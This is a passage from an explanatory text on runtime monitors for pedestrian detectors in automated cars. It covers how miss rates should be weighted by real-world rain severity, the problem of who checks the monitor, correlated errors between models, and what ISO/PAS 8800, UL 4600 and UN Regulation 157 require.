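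An hour without a warning does not necessarily lead to an accident, because most of the time nobody is in the car's way, and the detector still finds most of the people who are. Estimating the risk of injury during unwarned time therefore requires figures for how often people are in the way and how often the detector misses them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for effective measures of whole-vehicle safety as an area of active research, which makes it harder to connect such measures with the performance of a learned component.

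In a published test, Enlil's rainfall model for KITTI missed at most about 10% of general losses. That figure is not a suitable value for m, because Langford drew the test contexts evenly from each parameter's range, and real rain is not distributed evenly.

The difference can be large because a behaviour model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between two categories. Suppose it misses 40% of the harmful contexts just past the boundary and 2% of the rest. If the test contexts are drawn evenly and 21% of the harmful ones are near the boundary, the test miss rate is 0.21 × 40% + 0.79 × 2%, or 10%. On the road, moderate rain may be much more common than a cloudburst. If 70% of harmful rain is near the boundary, the miss rate is 28.6%, and the unwarned time in the first calculation rises from 0.2% to almost 0.6%. The extra misses are less serious, since rain near the boundary reduces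 recall only slightly more than the limit allows, which is another reason to report results separately for each band of severity.

Developers can correct for this if they know how often each band occurs, by multiplying the miss rate in each band by that band's share of real harmful rain and adding the results. Weather records give rough estimates of the shares, and Groß and colleagues used such records to set up their traffic-sign tests. The miss rates would still come from simulated rain. Patel and Jung conclude from their lidar experiments that a performance target met under one condition counts as evidence under another only after the system has been tested under the second.

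The timing of the misses also matters. A 10% miss rate could mean that the model misses one image in ten during every shower, in which case the car would still receive a warning within a fraction of a second. It could also mean that the model misses one shower in ten entirely, so that the car drives through it at full speed. The second pattern is a real possibility because a behaviour model's errors depend on the context, and a context such as a drop on the lens can last for minutes. Developers should therefore count missed episodes as well as missed images.

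### Who checks the behaviour model?

A behaviour model is a neural network trained on examples, so the doubts about the detector apply to it too. If the detector needs a monitor because nobody can be sure how it behaves in dust, the monitor would seem to need its own monitor, and so on.

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied an unmanned aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre line as it taxis along a runway. They built a second model that calculates, from moment to moment, the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line. Part of this model consists of 280 decision trees trained on simulated runway images. These images came from the same simulated airports, weather and times of day as those the team's industrial partners had used for the neural network, although the images themselves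 were different. Any condition missing from those environments would therefore be missing from both models.

Asaadi and colleagues designed their model to spread its probability evenly over all possible positions when the readings are unlike the data it was built from. However, the model divides the runway's width into nine intervals, and seven of them lie within 2 metres of the line. If all nine are equally probable, a reading that should leave the position completely unknown still produces 7/9, or about 78%, confidence that the aircraft is where it should be. An operator who accepted 75% confidence would never receive a warning from such a reading.

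One partly correct reply to the regress is that the behaviour model has an easier task than the detector. It chooses among three categories, while the detector has to locate every pedestrian, and developers can simulate as many training examples as they like. However, Enlil's uneven accuracy shows that some phenomena remain difficult, and the extra examples help only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

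Another reply is that neither model has to be perfect as long as they fail on different occasions. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of rainy images and the behaviour model fails to give a warning in 10%. If the errors are independent, both occur in 2% of rainy images. If the behaviour model fails only on images where the detector also fails, both occur in 10%. Both models process the same camera image, so independence would be a poor assumption. Giving the behaviour model a different input, such as data from a rain sensor or lidar, would make independence more plausible.

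Developers can also end the chain with something simple enough to inspect, such as the decision tree in an uncertainty wrapper or SMIRK's rules about what is physically possible. A car could be slow by default and speed up only when the behaviour model indicates that conditions are harmless. A model that crashed or returned nothing would then delay the car without endangering it, but one that wrongly indicated harmless conditions would still be dangerous.

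The most convincing reply is that the regress ends with a measurement. Developers can run the detector and the behaviour model together on images for which they know the right answers, and count how often the detector misses a pedestrian without a warning. The result applies to the pair, so no third model is needed to check the second. Developers still need evidence about conditions outside the test. A manufacturer that relies on this reply has to collect enough images of real rain, dust and glare to make the count meaningful, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

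### What standards and rules require

The main standards require an argument but leave the method largely to the manufacturer. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, covers AI systems that meet their safety requirements in only part of their input space, such as a detector that reaches its recall target only in clear weather. Patel and Jung explain that developers have to identify such cases and report them to those responsible for the larger system. According to Nolte and colleagues, the specification also requires a traceable link between safety at vehicle level and the safety of the AI component, but gives no specific method for making it. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, an independent assessment of it, and indicators that show after release whether its claims still hold. It sets no pass mark for performance. Under UN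 Regulation No. 157, which applies to cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, manufacturers have to show the approval authority that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD. The system also has to detect when it is about to leave the ODD and ask the driver to take over. UN working groups have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use.
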